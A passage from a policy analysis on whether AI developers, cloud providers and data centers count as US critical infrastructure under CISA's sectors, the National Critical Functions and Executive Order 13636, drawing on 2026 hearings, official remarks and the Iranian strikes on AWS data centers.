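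It interpreted "entity" to mean an organization, excluding software, equipment and buildings, so OpenAI can be in a sector but ChatGPT cannot. The statutory definition of critical infrastructure applies to systems and assets rather than organizations.

Under CISA's interpretation, a commercial AI developer is almost certainly in the IT Sector. A company that makes image-generating software is in a sector, even though a graphic design firm that uses the software is probably in none. A developer that never releases anything is the hardest to classify, because it might resemble a think tank more than a software company.

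Under so broad a reading, belonging to a sector is very weak evidence of an organization's importance, because most organizations in the country would belong to one. Anthropic would share this status with casinos and funeral homes. Membership is useful for finding the right agency to contact, or for checking whether a law that covers sector members might apply, but it can't support an argument that the government already regards AI developers as vital.

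CISA described sector membership as a starting threshold for incident reporting and proposed further criteria based on size and activity, because it did not intend to make every member report. Ropes & Gray's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, a law firm's summary, says CISA estimated that more than 300,000 entities would be covered. The Food and Agriculture sector alone had about three times that many restaurants and other food service establishments, according to its profile.

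The rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), so CISA's reading could change. But a narrower final rule would more likely reduce the number of companies that must report than remove software companies from the IT Sector, because their place in the sector comes from the 2016 plan, which the rule would not amend.

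### Andersen's view of AI

In June 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, seemed to disagree with calls from some in industry for the government to label AI as critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he described AI as something "generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides. He said the things that make AI work, such as data centers and communications infrastructure, were "probably critical".

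Andersen also said that CISA was moving away from classifying whole sectors as critical and would concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage. Possible examples were power grid connections, communications networks, transportation systems and health care databases.

Andersen's position is mostly compatible with CISA's proposed rule, because CISA was deciding in 2024 which organizations belong to a sector, while Andersen was discussing whether a technology is critical infrastructure. Anthropic can belong to the IT Sector even if nothing it owns is critical infrastructure, just as a maker of salon booking software can.

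It also makes sense to avoid classifying "AI" as a whole, because the term covers everything from spam filters to models that write software for banks, and nobody could work out the consequences of losing all of it. Andersen's focus on specific systems is closer to the statute than a list of sectors is, and it would still let CISA decide that one developer's system was critical.

His reason for treating AI differently from its inputs is less convincing. AI could be critical even though it depends on data centers and communications networks, just as water treatment plants are critical even though they depend on electricity. When the Department of Homeland Security assessed the IT Sector in 2009, it examined how failures in energy, water, transportation and communications would affect the sector, but did not suggest that these dependencies made IT products less critical. The statute defines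 critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have on the country, so a system can qualify even if it depends on many others.

If several utilities needed an AI model to balance the grid, the model would still depend on chips, electricity and network connections. But restoring the data center would not help those utilities if the developer's software had failed.

Andersen may have meant only that AI systems have not reached this point. That would be reasonable given the outage evidence, which suggests that the country could probably cope with losing one developer for a week. But this judgment would depend on how much people relied on AI in 2026 and could change as they came to rely on it more, whereas an argument from derivation would exclude AI permanently.

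Andersen's remarks carry less legal weight than a rule or a presidential directive, and they did not amend the 2016 plan. But they are the best evidence of what CISA's leadership thought in mid-2026, and they suggest that the agency was unlikely to treat a developer as critical merely because it belonged to the IT Sector.

### The Mercatus critique

The breadth of the sectors matters more if Congress uses them to decide who must follow a law. In *Critical Risks*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mittelsteadt (2024) argued that the categories are too broad and vague to support AI regulation. He was concerned mainly with rules for AI used in critical infrastructure, but the objection applies equally to a law that regulates developers because of their sector.

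Mittelsteadt accepts that some government action may be justified. He cites cyberattacks on a Florida water plant and the Colonial Pipeline, and thinks AI could make such risks worse. But he objects that the official categories of critical infrastructure go well beyond the power, water and pipelines most people think of, and include perfume, vehicle paint and vanpools. By his count, based on CISA documents, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the US economy. This may count some activity twice, since a drug maker could fall under both chemicals and healthcare, but a somewhat smaller figure would still support his point.

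Mittelsteadt attributes the category's breadth to the system's original purpose. After September 11, the government wanted to collect and share information about threats, and it made sense to include as many organizations as possible because a company lost very little by receiving a warning it didn't need. An overly broad category does more harm when it is used for regulation, which imposes costs on everyone it covers. He argues that Congress began attaching regulation to this information-sharing system when it passed CIRCIA.

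He expects three problems if AI rules follow. Officials would have to choose which parts of an enormous category to address first, and might focus on what interests them instead of protecting the power grid. Companies would not know whether the rules applied to them, and might delay using AI until they found out. Finally, a law that its sponsors considered narrow could regulate AI across most of the economy.

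CIRCIA has borne out Mittelsteadt's warning about uncertainty. In March 2024, he complained that CISA had yet to issue rules two years after Congress passed the law. More than two and a half years later, the final rule was still not out. A similar delay in an AI law would leave developers unsure of their obligations through several generations of models.

Mittelsteadt's example of overregulation is weaker. He argues that a 2023 bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on AI systems that directly manage or operate critical infrastructure could cover a driverless Lyft car, because ride-sharing belongs to the Transportation Systems Sector. But he also notes that the bill used the 2001 statutory definition. Under that definition, being in a sector isn't enough, because losing Lyft's cars would have to be debilitating to the country.

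Mittelsteadt could answer that the definition has no numerical threshold, so a regulator might interpret it as broadly as the sectors. DHS's old asset database included petting zoos, which shows that officials can overlook the definition. But the danger would come from a careless regulator, whom courts could hold to the words "so vital" and "debilitating".

The best reply to the broader critique is that a law can use the sectors as an outer boundary and then add its own criteria. The breadth of the IT Sector does little harm if those criteria exclude most of its members. CISA took this approach in its proposed rule, published a month after Mittelsteadt's brief, in response to commenters who wanted the rule to cover only critical infrastructure or some part of it. Mittelsteadt expected CIRCIA to do little damage, partly because CISA was already working to narrow its scope.

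This reply is persuasive for incident reporting, where CISA has reason to want reports from many kinds of company, but less so for AI regulation. If the additional criteria alone identify the right companies, the sectors contribute almost nothing. A law aimed at frontier developers could describe them directly, for instance by the computing power they use in training, without mentioning sectors.

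Mittelsteadt wants rules about AI inside infrastructure to apply to a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure, which Congress would create. He takes the idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber policy. He thinks a list created by the executive branch would be too easy to expand. The month after his proposal, Biden himself ordered a list of systemically important entities in NSM-22. Trump later ordered a review of that memorandum, which shows that an executive list is also easy to abandon.

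## Cloud providers, data centers and the Communications Sector

AI developers need other companies to house their computers and carry their traffic. Some of these suppliers belong to the IT Sector, as the developers do, and others to the Communications Sector. A few fit both sectors, or fit neither well. Data centers are the most disputed case, partly because people use "designation" to mean different things.

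### The five segments

DHS's *Communications Sector-Specific Plan* (2015) divides the sector into five segments by how signals reach users. The broadcasting segment covers over-the-air radio and television. The cable segment consists of more than 7,700 systems that bring video, telephone service and broadband to homes and businesses. The satellite segment relays voice, video and data from orbit, and the wireless segment includes mobile phones and Wi-Fi. The wireline segment matters most to AI companies because it includes private business networks and the internet backbone as well as the old telephone network.

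CISA's *Introduction to the Communications Sector Risk Management Agency* lists the same five segments and adds the transport networks that support the internet, though the wireline segment seems to include most of these already.

The 2015 plan is out of date, but it is still the public version. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended an update. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says CISA gave GAO a new plan in September 2025 but could not find it online.

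The five segments all carry information from a sender to a recipient, while a model developer produces the information. When someone asks Claude a question, Anthropic's software composes the answer, and a phone or cable company delivers it. DHS made roughly the same distinction in 2015, when it wrote that the IT Sector depends on communications networks to deliver applications and services, while the Communications Sector gets its routers, switches and software from the IT Sector.

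In the plan, DHS described the internet as an ecosystem of "suppliers, networks, and service providers" and placed them all in the Communications Sector. By "service providers", DHS probably meant companies that provide internet service. The phrase could also cover companies that provide services over the internet, such as OpenAI, but then every online shop would be a communications company. The sentence after that description also treats software and operating systems as outside the sector.

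A corporation can still have businesses in both sectors. SpaceX makes Grok and runs the Starlink satellite network, which is clearly in the Communications Sector's satellite segment whether or not SpaceX trains models.

### Where each supplier fits

| Layer | Most likely sector | How clear the placement is |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Information Technology, with its network services in Communications | Straddles both |
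| Leased data center | Information Technology or Communications | Unclear if the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling |
| Private fiber | Communications (wireline) | Clear |
| Internet exchange | Communications and Information Technology | Straddles both |
| Chip maker | Information Technology | Clear |

Chip makers fit easily in the IT Sector because DHS listed semiconductor production among its activities in 2009. They are weaker candidates for the statutory definition, at least if the test is the effect of losing them for a week. Chips already in data centers keep working when a factory stops, so the main effect would be a delay in building new data centers. Losing a leading factory for a year would be much more serious. The definition depends on the effect on the United States and doesn't restrict where an asset is located, so it could include the factories in Taiwan that make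 many of the most advanced AI chips.

A cloud company's fiber between its own data centers belongs in the wireline segment because DHS included private enterprise data networks there. The short cables connecting chips inside one building are better seen as part of the computer.

An internet exchange, where separate networks pass traffic to one another, fits the Communications Sector's plan and the IT Sector's plan about equally well. The internet backbone is part of the Communications Sector's wireline segment, while routing and connection are among the IT Sector's six functions. DHS also counted routing equipment in data centers as part of the communications networks that need electric power.

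Renting out servers and storage is an IT service, so a cloud platform is mainly in the IT Sector. DHS's Communications plan discusses cloud computing as one of several technologies that had changed the industry since 2010, but this is weak evidence that DHS considered cloud companies part of the Communications Sector. A better argument for including them is that they also sell networking, and a provider that carries a customer's data from Virginia to Oregon over its own fiber is doing what a communications company does.

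Leased data centers are the hardest to classify. A landlord such as Digital Realty does not make an IT product, and it transmits information only insofar as it sells connections. Equinix, which also leases data center space, sat on the IT Sector's industry council in 2016, so there is some precedent for putting landlords in that sector. A landlord that rented out an empty building with a power supply would fit much less well in either the IT or the Communications Sector. It might fit better under Commercial Facilities, which includes rental apartment buildings.

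Falling into both sectors matters less than it otherwise would because CISA is the responsible agency for both. It could still affect which industry council a company joins, or which criteria apply to it under CISA's proposed incident-reporting rule.

Of these suppliers, large cloud platforms have the best case for owning critical infrastructure in the statutory sense. Montgomery describes an October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which a misconfiguration in one region disrupted Venmo, Delta Air Lines, AT&T, Zoom and some global banks. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. It was probably not debilitating, but a week-long one might have been. By Montgomery's figures, AWS, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the cloud market, so customers of one would have few large alternatives.

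This supports Andersen's view that data centers are "probably critical". But the argument is based on banks, airlines and phone companies, and would be just as strong if no AI developer rented from AWS.

The American Security Project raises a different danger, which doesn't depend on what a data center computes. Attackers could start or stop work on the chips, abruptly changing one facility's electricity demand by more than 100 megawatts, and the shock could spread through the grid. In the months after September 2025, data centers began disconnecting unexpectedly from the Eastern and Texas grids, and the industry changed how it models and monitors such large users.

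If a data center's sudden failure could black out a region, its incapacity would cause the harm, as the statute requires. A data center training a model that nobody uses yet could then be critical infrastructure because of its power demand. As a matter of engineering, it seems right that the vital system is the grid and that utilities should be able to cope with losing a customer. But the definition has no exception for harm that better engineering elsewhere would have prevented.

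### The dispute over data centers

On April 29, 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing to examine whether DHS had the authority, resources and structure to defend data centers, telecommunications networks and satellites, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026).

Montgomery testified that data centers and cloud infrastructure "fall in part under both sectors", meaning IT and Communications. He thought technology had blurred the line between the two, and that Congress could not tell how CISA saw that line because the plans were ten years old. He recommended that Congress require CISA to explain where data centers and cloud infrastructure belong.

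In his written testimony, Montgomery asks for only one new sector, for space systems. MeriTalk reported after the hearing that Congress was also considering designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure, and credited Montgomery with pushing the idea. He may have gone further in his spoken remarks.

The industry witnesses gave some indirect evidence in their statements, which the committee published with that of Visner (2026), who chairs the board of a threat-sharing center for space companies. Scott Algeier, who runs the IT Sector's equivalent, the IT-ISAC, wrote that its members came from almost every segment of the sector, including data centers, cloud providers, semiconductor manufacturers and AI. Robert Mayer, who chairs the Communications Sector's industry council, wrote about networks and their supply chains and did not claim data centers for his sector. This suggests that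 the companies regard data centers as mainly an IT business, although Algeier was describing the IT-ISAC's membership, not interpreting a directive.

In June 2026 the American Security Project wrote that the data center industry "lacks a CI [critical infrastructure] designation" under NSM-22, and that data centers therefore "fall under various CI sectors". This does not flatly contradict Montgomery, because it means that data centers have no designation of their own, not that they fall outside the existing sectors.

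Montgomery and the American Security Project disagree little about the current classification. Montgomery was describing which of the existing sectors data centers belong to, while the American Security Project meant that none of the 16 is named for them. Casinos are in a similar position, since they belong to the Commercial Facilities sector and have no sector of their own. Neither claim about data centers establishes that a particular one meets the 2001 definition.

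For a commercial cloud provider, CISA is the federal agency responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers and leading the response to an attack on them, whichever of the two sectors the provider is placed in. The American Security Project therefore goes too far when it concludes that no agency has this responsibility. Its complaint about divided responsibility is fairer for organizations that run their own data centers, since a bank would normally deal with the Treasury and a weapons manufacturer with the Defense Department.

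The conclusion is closer to the truth as a description of practice, though, because an agency can be responsible for something on paper but have hardly any staff to do it. Montgomery cited press reports that CISA had cut the staff of its Stakeholder Engagement Division by as much as 95%. A joint task force on supply chains, which had linked the IT and Communications sectors since 2018, expired in January 2026.

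The American Security Project wants Trump to add AI data centers as a seventeenth sector by amending or replacing NSM-22. The group would limit the sector to the largest facilities, using a threshold from Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on data center permits. CISA would remain in charge, so data centers might get a dedicated staff but not a new agency.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

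On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes this damage to debris, while Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that a drone hit close to the site. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

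AWS described structural damage, loss of power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. It normally protects customers by dividing each region into at least three availability zones. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes these as separate groups of data centers up to 100 kilometers apart. A customer whose systems fail in one zone can switch to another.

The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they assumed only one zone would go down. Customers were responsible for keeping their own backups farther away. Some services in the third zone also had trouble because they depended on the other two.

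On March 3, w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reported at least 25 AWS services disrupted and 34 degraded. The affected services included EC2, which rents out servers; S3, which stores files; Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand; and two database services. These are general cloud services that all kinds of businesses use.

The National (2026) reported that several major lenders, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, had interruptions to their mobile apps and phone banking at the same time. The timing suggests that AWS was the cause but doesn't prove it for every bank. Montgomery told the subcommittee that the outage left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transportation, food delivery and financial services.

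Chan had called the disruption "localized and limited" two days after the attack. This does not necessarily contradict Montgomery's account, because Chan was comparing it with earlier AWS software failures that spread around the world. The damage was serious but confined to the Gulf.

On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirates zones or had left in the Bahrain region. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that work was continuing at two other sites in the Emirates. Most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

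None of this shows that the facilities were critical infrastructure under US law. Facilities abroad can qualify, but the people who lost services were mainly in the Gulf, and there is no sign of a debilitating effect on the United States.

The attacks are better evidence of what happens when a cloud region is lost. The physical damage lasted for months, whereas the AI outages of 2026 mostly ended within hours, and the effects reached people who did not know they were AWS customers. But most of the businesses recovered by moving elsewhere, which suggests that even a destroyed region may be replaceable.

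A large AI developer might find it harder to move to another region, because it needs many specialized chips and no other region may have enough of them idle. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, saying that computing capacity for AI is already scarce. Copie's business benefits when AWS expands, but developers' long-term contracts for computing also point to a shortage. An attack on a few US sites that a developer relied on could therefore degrade its service for much longer than a software fault would.

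### The UK's designation

In September 2024, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that data centers were now Critical National Infrastructure. It was the first such designation since space and defense in 2015.

The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* describes the practical changes. A dedicated team of senior officials would monitor threats to data centers. Operators would get priority access to security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and the government would coordinate access to the emergency services after an incident. The announcement set no security requirements, but the government had already said it would impose duties on providers of essential infrastructure through a separate law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

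Most of this resembles what CISA is supposed to offer any company in one of its sectors. The UK gave data centers their own entry on the list and their own team, which is roughly what the American Security Project wants the United States to do. The UK did not assess data centers individually, so a small one that stores photographs has the same general status as one that stores patients' records.

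The British and American legal tests also differ. Cook's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK* gives the British definition as infrastructure whose "loss or compromise" could have a major detrimental impact on matters such as essential public services, national security or the functioning of the state. The American definition uses "incapacity or destruction" instead. Theft of model weights fits the American wording poorly but would count as compromise under the British definition.

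The UK government said the designation covered cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as well as the buildings they use. It did not mention companies that rent from those operators. Google is covered as a cloud operator, but an AI developer that only rents capacity would need another basis for claiming the same status.

### Whether a supplier's status passes to its customer

Suppose an AWS region is critical infrastructure because a week-long outage would stop payments and ground flights. An AI developer that runs its models there might say it is part of critical infrastructure too.

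The statutory definition depends on the effect of losing a system, so a cloud region's status as critical infrastructure is no evidence that an AI developer using it also qualifies. If the whole region failed, the banks and airlines that rely on it would fail too, but if only the developer's software failed, the region and its other customers would keep running.

A company's sector depends on its own line of business, not its suppliers', so an AI developer that leases fiber from a phone company remains an IT company. DHS made the distinction between communications companies and their customers fairly explicit in 2015, when it described the other critical infrastructure sectors as "customers" responsible for arranging their own backup connections.

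The inference from a vital model to a vital data center is stronger than the reverse. If several utilities could not balance the grid without a particular model, and the model could run in only one data center, then destroying the building would incapacitate the model, so the data center would be vital too. If the developer kept enough spare capacity with another provider, the model would still be vital but neither building would be.

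Data centers that serve a single AI developer come closest to an exception. If officials found such a data center critical, it would usually be because the country could not do without the models running there, which is also most of the argument for treating the developer's own systems as critical. That argument would not apply if officials were concerned about the data center's effect on the power grid, or wanted to preserve its chips for another user in an emergency.

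An AI developer that rents computing capacity in an ordinary cloud region with thousands of customers would have to show what the country would lose if the developer's own models stopped running while the data center stayed open.

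## AI development and the National Critical Functions

If a bank, a hospital and a power company rely on the same AI model, an agency that watches only one of their sectors could miss how far a failure of that model would spread. CISA designed its 2019 list of 55 National Critical Functions to address such cross-sector risks. An AI developer clearly performs at least one of these functions, but the functions are so broad that performing one is weak evidence of the developer's own importance.

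### Why CISA turned to functions

When CISA (2019) released the list of National Critical Functions, its director, Christopher Krebs, said the agency was moving away from looking at risk one sector at a time. CISA had consulted all 16 sectors, the federal agencies responsible for them, and a council of state and local governments. In *Status Update on the National Critical Functions*, Kolasky (2021) argued that infrastructure increasingly crossed sector boundaries, and that officials should look beyond individual assets and organizations to the services they produce together. At the time, he ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, which was developing the framework.

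The older approach of listing important assets covered only simple scenarios affecting a single asset or cluster, so it missed flaws shared by many assets. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) gives the example of large transformers. Losing one might not do enough damage to put it on DHS's priority list, but an attacker who exploited a flaw common to many could cause regional or national harm. An AI model that hundreds of companies use poses the same problem.

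CISA's definition of National Critical Functions covers those whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating, which is broader than the statute's "incapacity or destruction". A model secretly altered by an intruder fits CISA's wording better than the statute's, because it could corrupt the work that relies on it. Theft of model weights still fits poorly. The closest function is "protect sensitive information", which GAO says every sector performs, and one company's loss of its own secrets would do little to stop others from protecting theirs.

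CISA sorts the functions into four groups.

| Group | Functions | What the group covers | Closest to AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Sending and receiving data, for instance over the internet or by satellite | Internet-based content, information and communication services |
| Distribute | 9 | Moving goods, people and utilities | None |
| Manage | 24 | Processes that protect national security and public health and safety, such as elections | Cyber incident management, for developers that sell it |
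| Supply | 13 | Materials, goods and services for the economy, such as water and housing | IT products and services; research and development |

### Performing a function and supporting one

A company performs a function if it delivers the result itself, and supports a function if it supplies something the performer uses. CISA's definition doesn't make this distinction, but the list would be of little use without it, because almost every large company supports almost every function in some way.

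A developer that sells access to a model or a coding agent provides IT products and services, for the same reasons that it belongs to the IT Sector. Five of the IT Sector's six functions, all but the domain name system, appear in CISA's *National Critical Functions Set* under nearly the same names, so this is not independent evidence. As with the IT Sector, there is also a weaker case that a chatbot that searches the web provides internet-based content.

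Research and development is itself a function on the 2019 list, so a company that trained models only for its own research could perform it without having customers, even though such a company has a weak claim to belong to the IT Sector. The public list gives only the function's name, which doesn't limit it to companies with a product, but CISA may have meant something narrower.

Developers support most of the other functions but do not perform them. A utility distributes electricity even if its engineers plan maintenance with Claude, and a hospital provides medical care even if a model drafts the doctors' notes. GAO cites a 2021 biodefense commission report that counted ten sectors besides healthcare, including IT and water, as contributing to medical care, but a water company does not provide medical care by supplying a hospital. A developer that sold diagnoses directly to patients, with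 no doctor involved, would be closer to providing it.

An AI developer could matter more to the country by helping others perform a critical function than by performing one itself. If Anthropic stopped selling coding agents, thousands of other companies would still provide IT products. But a water utility that relied on Anthropic's model and had no substitute might be unable to supply water if it lost access.

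### Tracing a model through the water supply

CISA calls its method functional decomposition. Analysts break a function into sub-functions, identify the systems, assets and technologies each one needs, and record where functions depend on one another. By December 2021, CISA's National Risk Management Center had broken all 55 functions into 294 primary and 1,059 secondary sub-functions, and had divided many of those further, for a total of 3,319 sub-functions.

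GAO illustrates the method with "supply water", which CISA was breaking down into systems, such as public water systems, and assets, such as treatment plants. Suppose that a treatment plant's software sends sensor readings to a frontier developer's model, which replies with the amount of chemicals to add. The chain might then look like this:

1. Function: supply water
2. Primary sub-function: treat the water
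3. Secondary sub-function: add the right amount of chemicals
4. System: the plant's sensors, pumps and control software
5. Technology: the AI model that chooses the dose
6. Dependencies of the model: the developer's serving software, a data center and electricity

The chain can even loop back on itself, since the data center may need water for cooling.

A developer can be part of the chain without being a point of failure. If the model goes offline and an operator can work out the dose from a test kit and a printed table, the plant can keep running. The developer becomes a point of failure if the plant cannot treat water safely without the model and cannot replace it before the stored water runs out. Even then, the weak point might be a different company. If the plant bought its control software from a vendor that can switch to another model overnight, the plant depends more on the vendor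 than on the developer.

The developer would threaten the water supply nationally only if many plants depended on the same model. Kolasky's paper calls this pervasiveness, and gives the example of natural gas compressor stations that all use one manufacturer's pumps. It also mentions operating systems, some of which help deliver most of the 55 functions. Operating systems are a better comparison for a general-purpose AI model, which could be part of the chains for dozens of functions.

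The paper's list of vulnerabilities includes "provision by few entities", which plainly applies to frontier AI. But a few suppliers can cover for one another if they have spare capacity. The Colonial Pipeline had little such backup when it was hit by a cyberattack in 2021, according to a CISA analysis that GAO summarizes. The Plantation Pipeline ran alongside part of the route but was already at or near capacity. Companies would have needed many more fuel trucks, and there was a shortage of qualified drivers. Similarly, an AI developer whose chips were all busy could do little for a rival's customers if the rival's service failed.

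In 2020 CISA judged that nearly 40% of the National Critical Functions were local, meaning that a disruption in one place would not necessarily spread. A broken water treatment plant in Ohio, for example, would not normally affect the water supply in Arizona. But if plants in both states relied on the same AI model, a failure of that model could cut off water in both on the same day. This seems to be the best reason to examine AI developers by function, since a sector label would not show that shared dependence.

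The result also depends on how much harm counts as a failure. Kolasky's paper suggests an illustrative threshold for electricity of 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours. It adds that the country often will not tolerate disruptions far smaller than nationwide ones. Under a similar threshold for water, a developer would be a point of failure if one large city could not supply water without its model. The statutory definition would probably still not cover the model, because a two-day water failure in one city would not debilitate the United States.

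There is little public evidence that water utilities depend on frontier models in this way. CISA's published count of sub-functions predates ChatGPT's release by almost a year. "Treat the water" would remain a valid sub-function, but analysts would have to recheck which technologies plants use to do it.

### How far officials have used the functions

CISA began using the functions fairly quickly. It drew on them for its guidance on essential workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, its support for vaccine manufacturers, and the Colonial Pipeline analysis. By late 2021 Kolasky's center was also using them to study 5G networks and the move to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

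Few people outside CISA's headquarters seemed to know what the National Critical Functions were for. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO interviewed 25 officials and industry representatives concerned with four sectors, including IT. Seven knew about the framework and supported it. Most were uninvolved, unaware of it or unsure of its goals, and some could not tell where their own organizations fit.

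CISA's field staff were little better informed. Five of the six regional cybersecurity advisers in the review either did not use the framework or did not understand how it would affect the organizations they advised. One thought it was mainly about physical security. Officials at a state agency said CISA's presentations were too complicated to use. Two advisers in one region complained that CISA had not ranked the 55 functions, which made everything equally critical.

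CISA replied that people with local duties were the least likely to know about a tool for analyzing national risks. That is a reasonable answer for the field staff, and 25 interviews cannot represent every sector, but the reply doesn't explain why CISA had no available written plan for what the framework should achieve. DHS agreed to involve more people and document the framework's goals, both by a target date of October 2022.

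The functions appear to have had limited influence on how the government studies AI. For instance, federal agencies assessed AI sector by sector in early 2024, even though the functions were an obvious fit for a technology that so many sectors share.

Trump's 2025 order did not abolish the National Critical Functions. DHS's deadline for proposing changes passed in March 2026, but the order did not require DHS to publish the proposal. Trump also ordered a National Risk Register that would quantify the risks to infrastructure. The register could replace some of the work CISA had planned to do with the functions.

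Meanwhile, CISA had fewer people to do this work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, although it planned to hire more than 300 people for essential roles. According to TechTarget, Trump's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the National Risk Management Center's funding by $97.4 million, or 73%. Even a cut half that size would make it hard for the center to keep thousands of sub-functions up to date.

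In its October 2026 strategy, CISA promises to analyze infrastructure data to set priorities and to lead national work on securing new technologies, including superintelligence (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure*). The National Critical Functions would suit both tasks. But Andersen's emphasis on "crown jewels" suggests CISA's leadership was more interested in identifying particular systems.

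### The legal effect of performing a function

Performing a listed function has no direct legal effect on a company. CISA's definition describes activities and their importance, but it imposes no duty on the companies that perform them and sets out no procedure for naming those companies. A function may also lack a clear lead agency. The Environmental Protection Agency is the natural lead for supplying water, but GAO noted that many functions span several or all sectors.

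Biden gave the functions some presidential backing in a July 2021 memorandum on industrial control systems. In a passage Kolasky's paper quotes, he made it his administration's policy to safeguard critical infrastructure, "with a particular focus" on the systems that support the functions. The passage sets a priority for the government but gives companies no instructions. Trump's 2025 order doesn't help a developer either, since it expressly creates no right enforceable against the United States.

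The list of National Critical Functions can still have indirect legal effects. CISA's pandemic guidance on essential workers was advisory, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some states wrote it into their rules on workplace closures, which gave it legal force in those states. State and local authorities then decided which businesses qualified. An AI developer could similarly acquire rights or duties if a state or a federal regulator adopted the list in its own rules, but those rights or duties would come from the rules rather than the list.

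In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former DHS official Matt Hayden described designation as being identified as "a component of a national critical function". This is a fair informal description, but it doesn't imply that every company performing such a function is critical infrastructure. The functions include providing housing and IT products, so a homeowner who rents out a basement helps to perform one, as does a firm that makes booking software for salons. The functions are critical because the country could not cope if they failed as a whole, but most of the people and companies performing them could stop without a noticeable national effect.

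Kolasky, who formerly headed the center that developed the framework, told CyberScoop in August 2026 that he expected the government to eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. He evidently did not think that performing a listed function already gave them that status.

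## The Executive Order 13636 list of infrastructure open to catastrophic cyber harm

In February 2013, Obama ordered DHS to list infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. Unlike the sectors and the National Critical Functions, this list names companies. The list is secret, but the rules for compiling it are public. The theft of model weights fits these rules better than it fits the 2001 definition. However, a sentence in the rules about IT products might keep AI developers off the list, no matter how dangerous an attack on them would be.

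### How section 9 works

In section 9 of *Executive Order 13636* (Federal Register, 2013), Obama gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to identify critical infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". The order counts effects on national security, the economy, and the health or safety of the public. The Secretary had to consult industry, other agencies, state and local governments and outside experts, and apply "consistent, objective criteria".

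The order defines neither "catastrophic" nor "cybersecurity incident". The phrase "could reasonably" seems to require a plausible chain of events, not a probable one. Effects confined to one region can qualify if they are severe enough.

Only critical infrastructure can go on the list, and Obama's order repeats the 2001 definition of that term. For each candidate, DHS therefore has to decide whether losing it would debilitate the country and whether a cyber incident there could cause a catastrophe. A railroad bridge with no computers in it might meet the first test but not the second, because a hacker could do nothing to it.

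After choosing infrastructure for the list, DHS confidentially notifies the owner or operator and explains the basis for its decision. The owner can submit information and ask DHS to reconsider. If DHS refuses, the order gives the owner no grounds to sue, because it creates no enforceable rights. DHS reviews the list every year and sends it to the president. Other interested parties can also submit information, so a developer that wanted to be on the list could presumably argue for its inclusion.

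Companies on the list get priority for security clearances and some other federal help, but being listed gives no agency new power to regulate them.

### What is public about the list

The best public information about the list concerns its first version. Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication, used the Freedom of Information Act to get a redacted copy of DHS's July 2013 report. A DHS working group had identified 61 entities in five sectors. It also identified 13 "sectors, subsectors, or modes" in which it did not expect an incident at a single entity to be catastrophic. DHS withheld the names of the five sectors, but according to the Environmental Protection Agency, water was not one of them.

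The country needs drinking water, so its omission from the list suggests that the list is much stricter than sector membership. A likely explanation is that most water utilities serve one area and the working group considered entities one at a time. That approach could miss a flaw shared by hundreds of utilities. It could also miss a simultaneous failure of several AI developers, if customers could cope with losing any one of them. The order does not require DHS to consider entities one at a time.

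The five sectors may have included Information Technology. In June 2015 an FBI official, Stacy Stevens, told Inside Cybersecurity that the bureau and DHS agreed on which sectors carried the greatest cyber risks to national security. Since 2013, the year of the DHS report, Stevens's outreach unit had concentrated on five sectors: banking and finance, energy, transportation, IT and communications. The match could be a coincidence, since the FBI was deciding whom to brief and was not applying section 9.

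The list may have grown since 2013. DHS predicted at the time that greater dependence on computers would probably make incidents more damaging, and said it would re-evaluate the list every year. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, urged the department to publish more of its assessment so that Congress and the public could debate it, though he conceded that this might also inform the country's opponents.

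### The exclusion of IT products

Obama prohibited the secretary from identifying "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services", but defined neither category. The law firm Mintz's *Summary of Final Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2013) calls this sentence an "IT Carve-out", but the exclusion's scope is debatable.

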